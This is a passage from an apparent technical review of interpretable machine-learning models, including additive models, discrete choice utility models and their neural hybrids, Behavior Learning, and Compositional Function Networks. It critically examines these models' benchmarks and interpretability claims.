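CALMs were clearly better than EBMs on 11 datasets and never clearly worse. Compared with EBMs with pairs, they were better on one dataset, worse on 11 and tied on 12. In classification, EBMs with pairs and XGBoost each had the higher average accuracy on four datasets, and they tied on two. In regression, XGBoost had the lower average error on ten of the 14 tasks. None of the methods was tuned for individual datasets, so these margins could change. Ledent and Liu found their sparse additive networks comparable to or better than ordinary networks on six datasets, including ones on credit risk and heart disease.

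A CALM gives the reader about eight more curves than a plain additive model, while an EBM with pairs adds 14 or 15 heatmaps. But in a CALM, an input can also determine which curve applies to another input. In the bike model, the curve for temperature changes between 6 and 7 a.m., so moving the hour across that boundary adds 36 to 334 rentals that the curve for the hour doesn't show. Dotted lines and arrows mark such jumps on the plots. More conditions improve the fit. In the median regression task, CALMs closed 17% of the gap between EBM and XGBoost with one condition per curve and 49% with three, but with three, an input can have eight curves instead of two.

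A simpler answer may also be less accurate. In the CALM, moving from 8 to 10 a.m. on a working day always lowers predicted rentals by 353. In the model with pairs, the drop is mostly between 257 and 430, depending on the other inputs. That model had the smaller error on new data, so at least some of this variation is probably real.

### Correlated inputs

Even when each curve is constrained to average zero, the data may not determine how to divide an effect between two correlated inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the data determine only the sum f₁ + f₂. If they are strongly correlated, the separate curves are hard to estimate. For two inputs with linear effects and a correlation of 0.99, estimating the separate slopes takes about 50 times as many observations as it would with the same precision if the inputs were uncorrelated. The model can therefore predict accurately with far fewer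 observations than it takes to estimate the individual curves reliably.

Caruana and colleagues' second model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever (0.31) and in the last twelve months (0.30), six months (0.28) and three months (0.21). Each of these counts includes the next, so the data support the total of about 1.1 much better than its division into four parts. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the curves of correlated inputs. Correlation also affects editing. If the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease include part of the asthma effect, deleting the asthma curve leaves that part in the model.

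Retraining can reveal some of this uncertainty. Radenovic and colleagues trained each type of model 100 times on California house prices, changing only the random starting point. The average standard deviation of the curves was 0.99 for the NAMs and 0.20 for the Neural Basis Models. Steadier curves are easier to report, but they may still reflect an arbitrary split that the method makes every time.

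*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) presents a method that uses this ambiguity by working with the whole set of additive models that are almost as accurate as the best one. A user can ask for a curve with a certain shape, and the method returns the closest model in the set. In a diabetes example, it found one in which risk rises steadily with body mass index. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) examines which of many equally accurate models serves a particular user best. Choosing a curve that agrees with medical knowledge is sensible, but the curve is then not independent evidence for that knowledge, since other curves fit the data about as well.

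### How well people read the curves

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) asked people to rate how much mental effort different curves took to read. The number of kinks in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the ratings. This suggests that splines are easier to read than the step-shaped curves of an EBM, although the step-shaped curves are often more accurate. The study measured perceived effort, and a smooth curve that seems easy to read can still mislead.

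The CALM study tested whether people read the plots correctly by asking 25 participants how a bike-rental prediction changes when the hour changes. Thirteen of them described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning. Each person answered once with conditional curves and once with a main curve and heatmaps. They got 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The experienced participants got 65% and 31%, so familiarity with heatmaps did not help. The study did not balance the order of the two formats or the datasets behind them, so practice or an easier dataset may explain part of the difference. The questions also concerned the kind of change that conditional curves are designed to show. Even with those curves, participants got nearly half the questions wrong, a poor result for models whose main advantage is that people can read them.

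There is less evidence on whether people correct such models well. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, and the average rating for ease of understanding was 5.9 out of 7. The study did not test whether their edits improved predictions for new applicants. The participants also disagreed about what to edit. For example, the model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised these applicants' score anyway, one to keep the relationship monotonic and the other because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt".

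## Models of human choice: written utility functions against deep networks

Transport researchers and economists have predicted choices with additive formulas for more than fifty years. Their discrete choice models give each option a utility, a score for how attractive it is to a person, and turn these scores into the probability of each choice. Utility has an established meaning in economics, so readers can interpret this intermediate variable and the coefficients that produce it.

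### A utility for each option

In a simple model of travel, the utility of option i is

V_i = c_i + β_cost × cost_i + β_time × time_i,

where c_i is a constant for that option. A random part stands for everything the researcher did not observe, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing option i is

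P_i = exp(V_i) / (exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + …).

This is the multinomial logit model. Suppose β_cost is −0.2 per pound, β_time is −0.04 per minute and the constants are zero. A car trip that costs £8 and takes 20 minutes has a utility of −2.4. A train trip that costs £3 and takes 35 minutes has a utility of −2.0. The probability of taking the train is exp(−2.0)/(exp(−2.0) + exp(−2.4)), or 0.60.

The ratio β_time/β_cost is the value of time, here £0.20 per minute or £12 per hour. If the train became ten minutes faster, the operator could charge £2 more without losing passengers. Planners use the value of time to weigh the time a new line would save against its cost.

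The ratio is more meaningful than either coefficient alone because the data cannot determine the scale of utility. The model sets that scale by fixing the spread of the random part. If unobserved influences were twice as strong, both fitted coefficients would be half as large, but their ratio would still give a value of time of £12 per hour.

### Prediction loss and interpretation loss

An early theoretical comparison of this model with deep networks came from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*. They considered choices between two options and measured two kinds of error. Prediction loss is the share of choices that a model gets wrong. Interpretation loss is the average squared difference between the true probability s*(x) of choosing an option and the model's estimate s(x):

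L_e(s) = E[(s*(x) − s(x))²].

Wang and colleagues interpret the function s instead of the network's weights. Its slopes show how a price change affects demand, and its average gives the market share. The ratio of its slope in time to its slope in cost gives the value of time, which equals β_time/β_cost in a logit model with a linear utility.

The network's approximation error is never larger than the linear logit's on either loss, because the network class contains the linear logit model. Two ReLU units can reproduce any weighted sum v exactly, as ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v).

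The harder question is estimation error. The experiments used a network with five layers of 100 units and about 50,000 weights. Its VC dimension is roughly 3 million, larger than any sample in the study, so the usual bound is useless. Wang and colleagues turn to Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random coin flips on the sample. The estimation error in interpretation loss is at most four times this complexity, which, ignoring constants, is at most

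√(log d) × (√(2 log D) + 1) × M₁M₂…M_D / √N.

Here d is the number of inputs, D the number of layers, N the sample size and M_j the size of layer j's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The expression does not include the number of weights, and a penalty on large weights can keep the product of the M_j small, but the product grows quickly as the M_j increase. With 20 inputs, five layers and 10,000 observations, the expression is 0.05 if every layer has size 1 and 1.5 if every layer has size 2. The second value is uninformative because interpretation loss cannot exceed 1. The bound was also loose in the simulations, where the network did much better than the bound guaranteed.

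### What changed with sample size

The three simulations used 20 or 50 inputs and between 100 and a million observations. The real data were 780,000 trips from the 2017 US National Household Travel Survey, and the task was to predict each trip's purpose or means of travel.

| Data | Linear logit | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear utility | Slightly better | Close behind; needs about 10,000 observations to come near the minimum loss |
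| Simulated, utility with squares | Stops improving at about 1,000 observations | Better even in fairly small samples; reaches its best at 100,000 to a million |
| Simulated, squares and products, some inputs missing | Worse | Better, but never reaches the minimum loss |
| Travel survey | Better at about 1,000 observations, then stops improving | Better above 10,000 and still improving at 500,000 |

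The first row is the most surprising, because the network had about 2,000 times as many parameters as the logit model and this barely hurt its results. In the survey, the probability of driving rose with distance almost in a straight line in the logit model, but levelled off for long trips in the network.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the network gives better predictions and interpretations unless the researchers know the correct utility and have a small sample. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the logit model always had a linear utility. In the second simulation, adding the squares of the 20 inputs would have removed the approximation error with only 20 more coefficients. Wang and colleagues reply that a network could receive the squares as inputs too. That is true, but the network would then also benefit from the researcher's knowledge, and the experiments do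 not compare the network with a carefully written utility.

A network can also have a low interpretation loss but the wrong slopes. In the train example, an extra pound on the fare lowers the probability of taking the train by about 0.048. Suppose a network adds a ripple of 0.01 × sin(10 × fare) to the true probability. Its interpretation loss is only 0.00005, but the ripple changes the slope by up to 0.1 per pound, so at some fares the network would predict that a higher price attracts passengers.

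Later studies found such errors in real data. In *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025), a standard logit model estimated the value of time at 12.64 dollars. A general-purpose graph network, which also uses the links between people or places, gave negative median values for both car and public transport, as if travellers would pay for a longer trip. Two graph networks with a structure based on choice theory gave reasonable medians. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that most models had medians close to the logit values, but several networks gave extreme values for some travellers. Cost and time should both lower utility, and the share of travellers for whom they did varied widely between models.

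### Adding a network to a written utility

Hybrid models keep a written utility for the quantities that researchers want to interpret and use a network for the rest. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, proposed the Learning Multinomial Logit model (L-MNL), in which

V_i = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + r_i(q).

The x's might be cost and time. The network r_i must use only other inputs q, such as age and income. Otherwise the coefficients are not identifiable, because adding 1 to β₁ and subtracting x₁ from the network's output leaves every prediction unchanged.

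Sifringer and colleagues tested the rule on simulated choices between two options. The true utility contained a price p with coefficient −1, an attribute a with coefficient 0.5, and the product of two other inputs, q and c. They repeated the experiment 100 times with 1,000 people for training and 200 for testing. The last three columns below give the average relative error.

| Model | Test accuracy | Coefficient of p | Coefficient of a | Ratio of the two |
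|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the correct utility | 77% | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| Logit without the product | 66% | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| L-MNL | 76% | 7% | 15% | 11% |
| Logit plus network, all inputs shared | 75% | 60% | 74% | 460% |

The second row shows how a coefficient can lose its meaning while the ratio changes little. The missing product becomes part of the random term, which raises the variance of the difference between the two options' random terms from 3.3 to about 5.7. Because the model fixes the spread of the random term, every coefficient should shrink by about 24%, close to the 27% in the table. Both coefficients shrink by the same proportion, so the shrinkage cancels in the ratio.

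The hybrid with shared inputs predicts almost as well as L-MNL, but its ratio is useless, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not show. L-MNL has a similar weakness if the network's inputs are strongly correlated with those in the written utility function, since the network can then learn part of the written inputs' effect indirectly. A very large network also overfits and distorts the coefficients.

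This misspecification was mild because the missing product was unrelated to p and a. The estimated value of time is less reliable if the model omits an influence related to cost or time. For example, if faster trains are also more comfortable and the model leaves out comfort, the time coefficient will include some of the effect of comfort.

The ratio also loses its meaning if cost enters the utility in the wrong form. Suppose the true utility is −0.04 × time − 2 × log(cost). An extra pound then matters less on an expensive trip, and the value of time is £6 per hour at a cost of £5 and £24 per hour at £20. A linear logit gives the same value for both trips, however much data it is fitted to.

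L-MNL does not solve this problem, because it keeps cost and time linear. It also cannot let income change a person's sensitivity to cost, because the network only adds to the utility. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) describes two alternatives. In TasteNet-MNL, a network computes each person's coefficients from characteristics such as income. ResLogit adds a residual network to the utilities but keeps the logit formula for the probabilities. *RUM-NN* (2025) instead allows the random parts to be correlated and follow other distributions.

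*Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* points out that even a well-estimated coefficient describes choices only under the conditions in which researchers observed them. For example, a toll raises the cost of driving but may also make the trip faster by reducing traffic, and the cost coefficient accounts only for the higher cost.

### Curves instead of coefficients

A more recent approach keeps the sum but learns a curve for each input, like the additive models used in medicine. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions*, divide a choice model into four parts: the function of each input, the rule that combines these functions into a utility, the formula that turns utilities into probabilities, and the loss. Boosting can learn the functions as long as the other three parts are differentiable.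 Researchers can therefore change the probability formula, for instance to group similar options, and still learn the functions the same way.

Each curve is made of polynomial pieces of degree three or lower. Researchers decide how smoothly the pieces join. They can also require that utility always falls as cost rises, but by less and less. The logarithmic utility above has this shape, and cubic pieces can approximate it closely.

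Salvadé and Hillel built nine kinds of choice model with four types of curve each and tested them on two sets of travel choices, one with 9,036 observations and one with 889. On held-out people, the models with curves had a lower cross-entropy than those with linear utilities in 35 of 36 comparisons. In some comparisons, the models differed in more than their curves. For example, the standard mixed logit model draws each person's coefficients at random, while the boosted version computes them from personal characteristics. The baselines were all linear, so the results do not show how the curves compare with a deep network.

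Smoother curves overfitted less than curves with jumps. They are also better for calculating the value of time, which is a ratio of two slopes. A step function has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps, so this ratio is undefined. Smooth cubic curves give a value of time that can vary with the cost and length of a trip. In most network hybrids, researchers can only estimate slopes at individual data points, with no guarantee about the slopes between them.

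### Behavior Learning: a hierarchy of optimisation problems

The models so far write down how attractive each option is. Ma, Liang and Li (2026), in *Behavior Learning (BL)*, also try to learn the constraints under which people choose. Their building block is

B(x, y) = λ₀ tanh(u) − λ₁ ReLU(c) − λ₂ |t|,

where x describes the situation, y is the response, and u, c and t are polynomials in x and y. The first term is the goal. The function tanh is S-shaped and levels off at 1, which represents diminishing returns. The second term penalises breaking the constraint c ≤ 0, and the third penalises departures from t = 0. A block can contain several terms of each kind.

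Suppose a person with budget x spends y, and the block's value is tanh(y) − 2 ReLU(y − x). Below the budget, spending more raises the value. Above it, each extra pound adds less than 1 through the first term and subtracts 2 through the second. The highest value is therefore at y = x, just as if the budget were a hard limit. Ma and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, large enough penalties make a local solution of the constrained problem a local maximum of the block.

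The probability of a response is proportional to exp(B/τ), where a smaller τ means more consistent choices. With a finite list of options and τ = 1, this is the logit formula with B as the utility.

A model can have one block or several layers of blocks, with the outputs of some blocks feeding into others. Ma and colleagues chose polynomials because a reader can inspect their coefficients as in a linear regression. But they use quadratic polynomials only in the single-block model, while the layered models use weighted sums by default to save computation. The single-block model can still have many coefficients to inspect, since a full quadratic in 12 variables has 91 and a block needs at least three such polynomials. Ma and colleagues also warn that high-order polynomials can make training unstable and sensitive to its starting point.

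A large enough Behavior Learning model can approximate any continuous, positive distribution of responses. The proof sets the penalties to zero and uses only the tanh terms, which form an ordinary network with one hidden layer. The flexibility therefore comes from the network inside the block, not from the constraints that give the block its economic interpretation.

Ma and colleagues tested the layered version on ten tabular datasets, including credit, income and wine quality, but none concerned travel choices. It predicted better than an ordinary network, and they found no significant difference between it and the best methods. They also compared a one-layer version with a network of similar size on images and text.

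| Accuracy | Behavior Learning | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.97% | 98.15% |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 89.26% | 88.79% |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.52% | 88.74% |
| Positive or negative reviews (Yelp) | 91.56% | 91.16% |

These scores show that the blocks reduce accuracy only slightly, but the digit model has 208,384 parameters, far too many for anyone to read it as optimisation problems.

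### What the coefficients of a block mean

Ma and colleagues propose a variant, Identifiable Behavior Learning, that replaces ReLU with a smooth version and |t| with t². They prove that its parameters are unique, apart from changes of sign in t and, for categories, a change of overall scale. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that different terms are always linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them can be zero. This assumption fails for the squared term as written. Since 4t² = (2t)², quadrupling the weight λ₂ has the same effect as doubling every coefficient in t, a redundancy like those in Zhan and Kang's formulas. Fixing the weight at 1 removes this redundancy, but with two squared terms, different constraints can still give identical predictions, because t₁² + t₂² is also the sum of the squares of (t₁ + t₂)/√2 and (t₁ − t₂)/√2.

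Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well the guarantees hold in very large models. They also say that the identifiable variant can recover the true model under misspecification. The theorem behind this claim shows that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the model grows with the sample. It doesn't show that any coefficient approaches a preference or a budget, and a growing model has no fixed set of coefficients to interpret.

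The form of a block also does not show that anyone is maximising anything. Ma and colleagues prove that every optimisation problem can be rewritten as utility maximisation by renaming its objective "utility". The economic interpretation therefore needs evidence beyond the model's fit to the data.

Their main example, a model of Boston house prices, illustrates the risk. In a model with two blocks in the first layer and one in the second, they identify a "location-sensitive" and an "economic-sensitive" buyer. Yet the economic-sensitive buyer's largest utility coefficient is −0.28, for access to highways. A second model has five blocks in the first layer, but its first two blocks have almost exactly the same coefficients as those in the first model. All the weights λ in both models lie between 0.997 and 1.004.

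Most likely, both models started from the same random numbers and training barely changed them. A common default is to draw the starting coefficients of a unit with k inputs from between −1/√k and 1/√k. The limits are therefore 0.29 for the 12 variables in the first layer, and 0.45 and 0.58 for the second and third layers of the larger model. The published coefficients fall within these limits. If this explanation is right, the buyer types reflect the random starting values rather than the housing market. Training the model from several different starts would show whether the same buyer types reappear, but Ma and colleagues report no such test for the housing models.

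## Compositional Function Networks: from sine waves to photographs

Choice models take their utilities and constraints from economics, whereas *Compositional Function Networks* (Li, 2026) proposes building blocks that belong to no particular field, such as waves, bell curves and polynomials. A first version appeared in July 2025, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a shorter one in its symposium proceedings in May 2026. The experiments range from a single sine wave to colour photographs, and the largest models have little in common with the smallest.

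### Nodes and ways to combine them

Li calls a base function a node. The library includes these four kinds:

- Gaussian: exp(−|x − c|²/(2w²)), a bump with centre c and width w
- Sinusoidal: A sin(ω(x·d) + φ), a wave with amplitude A, frequency ω and phase φ
- Polynomial: a₀ + a₁(x·d) + a₂(x·d)² + …
- Sigmoid: 1/(1 + exp(−s(x·d + o))), a smooth step from 0 to 1

Here x is the list of inputs, and x·d is their sum weighted by d. There are also linear, exponential and ReLU nodes. Some of these nodes are nearly the same as the units of a deep network. A sigmoid node is a unit with a sigmoid activation, and a sinusoidal node is a unit with a sine activation. The novelty is that one layer can mix several of these functions, and that a small model uses only a few of each.

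Nodes combine in three ways, two of which are sequential and parallel composition. In a sequential composition, each node's output is the next node's input. In a parallel composition, several nodes receive the same inputs, and the model adds their outputs, multiplies them or collects them in a list. For example, adding a sinusoidal node and a polynomial node can represent sin(x) + x². Multiplying the outputs of two linear nodes can give x₁x₂, which can't be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂.

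A conditional composition gives each node g_i, called an expert, a second node c_i that acts as its gate:

F(x) = [c₁(x)g₁(x) + … + c_N(x)g_N(x)] / [c₁(x) + … + c_N(x) + ε]

The gates are usually sigmoids, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two gates are 0.9 and 0.3, the first expert gets 75% of the weight and the second gets 25%. Gate values of 0.009 and 0.003 give the same weights. A gate near zero therefore doesn't mean its expert is switched off, and a reader has to look at all the gates together.

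The builder chooses the nodes and their arrangement, and gradient descent then fits all the parameters together. Li recommends arrangements for different kinds of tasks but, unlike Zhan and Kang, leaves automatic selection to future work.

### A wave and a set of rings

The easiest experiment uses noisy observations of a wave, x(t) = 2.0 sin(1.5t + π/4). The model is a single sinusoidal node.

| Parameter | True value | Fitted value |
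|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 2.0 | 1.9988 |
| Frequency | 1.5 | 1.4999 |
| Phase | 0.7854 | 0.7864 |

The model could fit only a sine wave, so the physical law that Li presents it as discovering from data was already built in. The approximation error was zero before training began, and the experiment tests only whether gradient descent can find three numbers. That search can still fail. If the observations cover 20 units of time, for example, gradient descent generally has to start within about 0.3 of the true frequency, or it settles on a wrong one. Li reports one successful run and no starting values. A test of discovery would offer the procedure several kinds of node and check whether it selects the sine.

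The target in the next experiment is a function of two inputs whose behavior changes from one concentric ring to the next. The model is a sum of ten nodes with fitted weights: five Gaussians, three sinusoids and two polynomials. If the polynomials are quadratic, the model has about 50 parameters. Its typical error on test data is 0.252 times the standard deviation of the target, so it leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained.

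The fitted parameters cast doubt on Li's interpretation of the Gaussians as a map of the different regions. The widest Gaussian has a width of 1.944, so two units from its centre it still has 59% of its full height. It affects predictions almost everywhere, and so do the waves and polynomials. At any point the prediction is a sum of ten overlapping contributions, some of which may largely cancel, and no node corresponds to a ring. A reader who understands each part may still be unable to tell why the total is high in one place and low in another.

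A conditional model of a similar target is easier to interpret because its intermediate variables have clear meanings. It computes each point's distance from the centre, which identifies the point's region. Four gates use this distance to divide the plane into rings and choose among four experts, such as a sinusoid for the innermost region and a polynomial for the next. The mean squared error is 0.0055, compared with about 0.030 for the ten-node sum, although the two targets may not be identical. The builder had to know that the regions were rings and how many there were. Even so, Li notes that the fitted boundaries are blurred and the fit within each region is approximate.

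Li also tested a model on three classes of points arranged in interlocking spirals, and it classified 99.67% of the test points correctly. Twelve nodes process the two coordinates, and their outputs pass through an ordinary network layer of weighted sums and sigmoids. Li suggests that the Gaussians pick out clusters while the waves and sigmoids follow the curves of the spirals. Removing each kind of node in turn would test this, but Li reports no such experiment.

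### How many nodes a guarantee needs

Li states that these networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired because they can include Gaussians or polynomials. The paper does not prove this and lists approximation guarantees as future work. Sums of Gaussians do have this property on a bounded region, but only if the builder can add as many as the target requires.

That number can be enormous. Placing Gaussians half a unit apart between −1 and 1 takes five for one input, 25 for two, and about 10²¹ for thirty. A cleverer placement may need far fewer, but Li's model for a dataset with thirty inputs has three. Polynomial nodes have a similar limit because each depends on a single weighted sum. One quadratic node cannot represent x₁x₂. Two can, because

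x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4,

but a general quadratic function of thirty inputs can require thirty.

A guarantee for networks of unlimited size therefore does not apply to a model small enough to read. Li acknowledges that, in practice, a network may do badly if the library lacks the right functions or the target has no clear compositional structure. Li also says that choosing nodes can take more knowledge of the field than using the universal unit of a deep network.

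### Three small medical and chemical datasets

The main benchmark compares two implementations of Compositional Function Networks with XGBoost and an EBM, the additive model built from small trees. One uses PyTorch, a deep-learning library, on a graphics processor, and the other uses NumPy, a general numerical library, on an ordinary processor. The three tasks are to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements of cell nuclei, to identify a type of wine from 13 measurements, and to predict the progression of diabetes from ten.

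The last column of the table gives a baseline. Monroy's *Tutorial 5* fits a plain logistic regression to the breast-cancer data, and CodeSignal's *Recall of the Linear Regression Basics* fits a linear regression to the diabetes data. Both use the same training and test split as Li.

| Task | Test cases | PyTorch | NumPy | XGBoost | EBM | Linear or logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
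| Breast cancer (accuracy) | 114 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Wine (accuracy) | 36 | 100% | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | – |
| Diabetes (typical error) | 89 | 59.1 | 51.2 | 57.9 | 51.4 | 53.9 |

On the breast-cancer data, the EBM makes three mistakes in 114 cases and the PyTorch model makes about one and a half on average. The 2025 version of the paper calls the difference statistically significant, but Li dropped the claim from the published version. Averaging over five runs adds little evidence, because the runs use the same 114 cases and differ only in their random seeds. Suppose the PyTorch model corrected two of the EBM's three mistakes and made no new ones. If the two methods were equally good, both disagreements would favour the same method half the time. Logistic regression also makes three mistakes, so this dataset can show little of the value of a more elaborate model.

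The wine data are even less informative, because three of the four methods make no mistakes. On the diabetes data, the NumPy model beats the EBM by 0.25, but its own error typically varies by 0.58 between runs. The PyTorch model does worse than linear regression.

The gap between the two implementations is larger than the gap between XGBoost and the EBM. Li describes the architectures as identical, but according to the appendix to the 2025 version, the NumPy model has an additional exponential node. That node may explain part of the difference, and training probably explains some of it too, because the PyTorch model's error varies by about 4.1 between runs. If changing the software or random seed matters this much, a comparison that uses default settings for XGBoost and the EBM cannot establish which approach is better.

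The test cases may also have influenced training. Li stopped training when the validation error stopped improving, but describes only one 80/20 split of the data. The paper calls the smaller part a validation set in one place and a test set in another. If it served as both, the networks' scores are better than they would be on new patients.

The benchmark models are also less readable than the description of the framework suggests. The outputs of the five or six nodes go into a hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, which has hundreds of weights. A reader can look up the width of a Gaussian, but its effect on the diagnosis depends on those 64 units. The scores therefore don't measure how well a readable composition performs. The benchmark also includes no deep network for comparison.

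A separate breast-cancer model comes closer. It has no hidden layer and applies a weighted sum directly to the original measurements and the outputs of six nodes. With about 230 parameters, it made one mistake in 114 cases. Li suggests that one of its Gaussians might respond to a specific range of tumour radius or texture. The formula doesn't allow this, because each Gaussian has a single width for all 30 measurements and so depends only on a patient's overall distance from its centre. Three standard deviations from the centre in radius has the same effect as three in smoothness or any other measurement.

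### What remains readable in photographs

On the MNIST digits, a deep sequence of nodes reached about 97% accuracy, slightly below the 98% that the small networks reached in Ma and colleagues' comparison. Li built three models for CIFAR-10, a harder test with 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

| Model | Main components | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
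| CFN-Conv | Convolutions in layers | 85.11% |
| DeepCFN | Convolutions arranged as in a ResNet | 93.79% |
| Hybrid DeepCFN | A wider version with standard network components added | 96.24% |

A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. ResNets are deep networks made of convolutions, with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. Li gives 93% to 94% as the usual accuracy of a ResNet, and 96.00% for WideResNet-28, a larger network from 2016. The hybrid correctly classifies 24 more of the 10,000 test photographs than WideResNet-28 does.

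The main building block of the image models is a "generic convolution" node with freely learned weights, which performs the same operation as a convolutional layer in any deep network. DeepCFN's accuracy is close to a ResNet's because the two do nearly the same calculation. The image models are therefore less readable than the sine-wave model, and their results don't support Li's conclusion that careful design can overcome the trade-off between interpretability and performance.

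The hybrid uses the layout of ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, but makes every layer 1.5 times as wide. This multiplies the number of weights in most layers by 2.25, for a total of roughly 25 million. One filter in an early layer combines a 3 by 3 area from each of 96 earlier outputs, so it has 864 weights. None of these weights has a meaning of its own, unlike the sine wave's three parameters, which had names in physics.

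The added components make the nodes even harder to interpret. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's output using statistics from the training images, so a weight's size no longer shows how strong its effect is. Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, a form of attention, use the whole image to compute a multiplier for each filter, so the same filter can matter a great deal in one photograph and hardly at all in another. The rise from 93.79% to 96.24% came from these components together with the extra width and better training methods, all of which are standard in deep networks.

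Li accepts that the image models have no transparent formula from input to output and that attention blocks hide part of what the nodes do. Li maintains that a reader can still follow the flow of information through the major components. A reader can do the same with any ResNet, but this only shows the order of the blocks, not what each has learned to detect. People can also display the first layer's filters as tiny colour patterns, as they can for any convolutional network.

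The library does contain more readable image functions. A Gabor node responds to stripes, and its parameters are their orientation, spacing and scale. If a model used Gabor nodes in its first layer, a reader could at least list the stripes it responds to. Li reports no CIFAR-10 accuracy for such a model, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy a readable image model would lose.

### Later versions

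In *Structural Compositional Function Networks*, Li (2026) returned to tabular data with much smaller models, with about 300 to 2,500 parameters. For each input, the model computes a "context" from all the other inputs, using a polynomial and a sine. It then predicts the outcome from the inputs and their contexts, using a weighted sum and a few other base functions.

This study is more careful than the first. It uses 18 datasets and divides each into ten parts, so that every case is tested once. The new model had significantly lower error than LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on three datasets and significantly higher error on seven, at the usual threshold of 0.05. Li also sets a stricter threshold of 0.0167 to allow for multiple comparisons, and only the seven losses remain significant at that level.

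One of the wins is on breast-cancer data that the paper appears to have used in an earlier comparison. The p-value was 0.354 in the earlier comparison and 0.047 in this one, which suggests how much the result depends on the details of a run. Li also compared the model with an ordinary network of two small hidden layers on six datasets, and each had the lower average error on three.

The wins are all on small scientific or medical datasets, and most of the losses are on larger ones. Li attributes the losses to smooth functions, which fit sudden changes poorly. House prices in California, for example, can jump at a school district boundary, and a decision tree can reproduce that jump with one split.

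The explanations are less convincing than the predictions. Li interprets the weights in each context as showing how the inputs influence one another, and reports that LDL cholesterol drives triglycerides and glucose in the diabetes data. But training only minimises the error in predicting the outcome. It doesn't make the context for triglycerides resemble triglycerides, so a large weight on LDL in that context need not describe any relationship between the two.

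The formula for the contexts has a further problem. It normalises the polynomial and the sine by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. With only two numbers, the result is always 1 for the larger and −1 for the smaller, apart from a tiny correction when they are almost equal. The pairs (5, 3) and (0.4, 0.1) both become (1, −1). If the code follows the formula, each context can take essentially two values, and the only information left is which function was larger. Yet the "law" that Li prints for the effect of LDL is a smooth curve:

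σ(0.70x + 0.12) + tanh(0.25x²), where σ is the sigmoid.

This formula cannot be the one the paper defines. At best it approximates the trained model, which would make it a post-hoc explanation. The formula's first term stays within about 0.025 of a straight line for x between −2 and 2, although Li describes it as a threshold.

Muhire (2026), in *Donor-Aware scRNA-seq Benchmarks for IBD Classification*, tested a version of this model on inflammatory bowel disease. Li was Muhire's academic advisor, so this is not an independent replication. The model had to distinguish patients from healthy donors by the proportions of cell types in their intestinal tissue. The classification setting in the public code crashed, so Muhire trained the model with squared-error loss instead.

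| Tissue | Donors | Li's model (AUC) | Best simpler or tree-based model on cell proportions (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, ulcerative colitis | 30 | 0.978 | 0.956 |
| Colon, Crohn's disease | 34 | 0.960 | 0.900 |
| End of the small intestine, Crohn's disease | 42 | 0.811 | 0.967 |

None of the differences between methods was statistically significant. Muhire estimates that detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC would take about 80 donors.

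The study also tested whether the map of influences was stable. Li had reported that the main pattern stayed the same in 19 of 20 runs with different starting values. Muhire instead changed the training donors and compared the strongest links between cell types across five runs. When the model used each cell type's share of all cells, the overlap between the top-ten lists was 0.026, where 1 means identical lists. Muhire attributes this to the shares having to sum to one, so an increase in one cell type lowers the shares of the others even if their numbers stay the same. When shares were calculated separately for epithelial, connective and immune tissue, the 20 strongest links were the same in all five runs. However, all the runs used the same random seed, so the links might still change with different starting values.

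## Functions learned or searched for instead of chosen by hand

Li's networks can mix waves, bumps and polynomials, but the builder still has to decide which function goes where. Two families of methods use the data to make more of these choices. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) learn a separate curve for every connection, and their users can then replace the curves with formulas. Symbolic regression searches through whole formulas and keeps the ones that fit best. Both can lower the approximation error when nobody knows the right base functions in advance, but choosing from such a large class of models takes more data and computation.

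### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

As Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, David Hilbert asked in 1900 whether combinations of continuous functions of two variables could produce every continuous function of three. He expected the answer to be no. In 1957 Vladimir Arnold proved that they could, and later that year Andrey Kolmogorov proved that functions of one variable and addition are enough. For n inputs between 0 and 1, every continuous function has the form

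f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + φ_q2(x₂) + … + φ_qn(xₙ)), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1.

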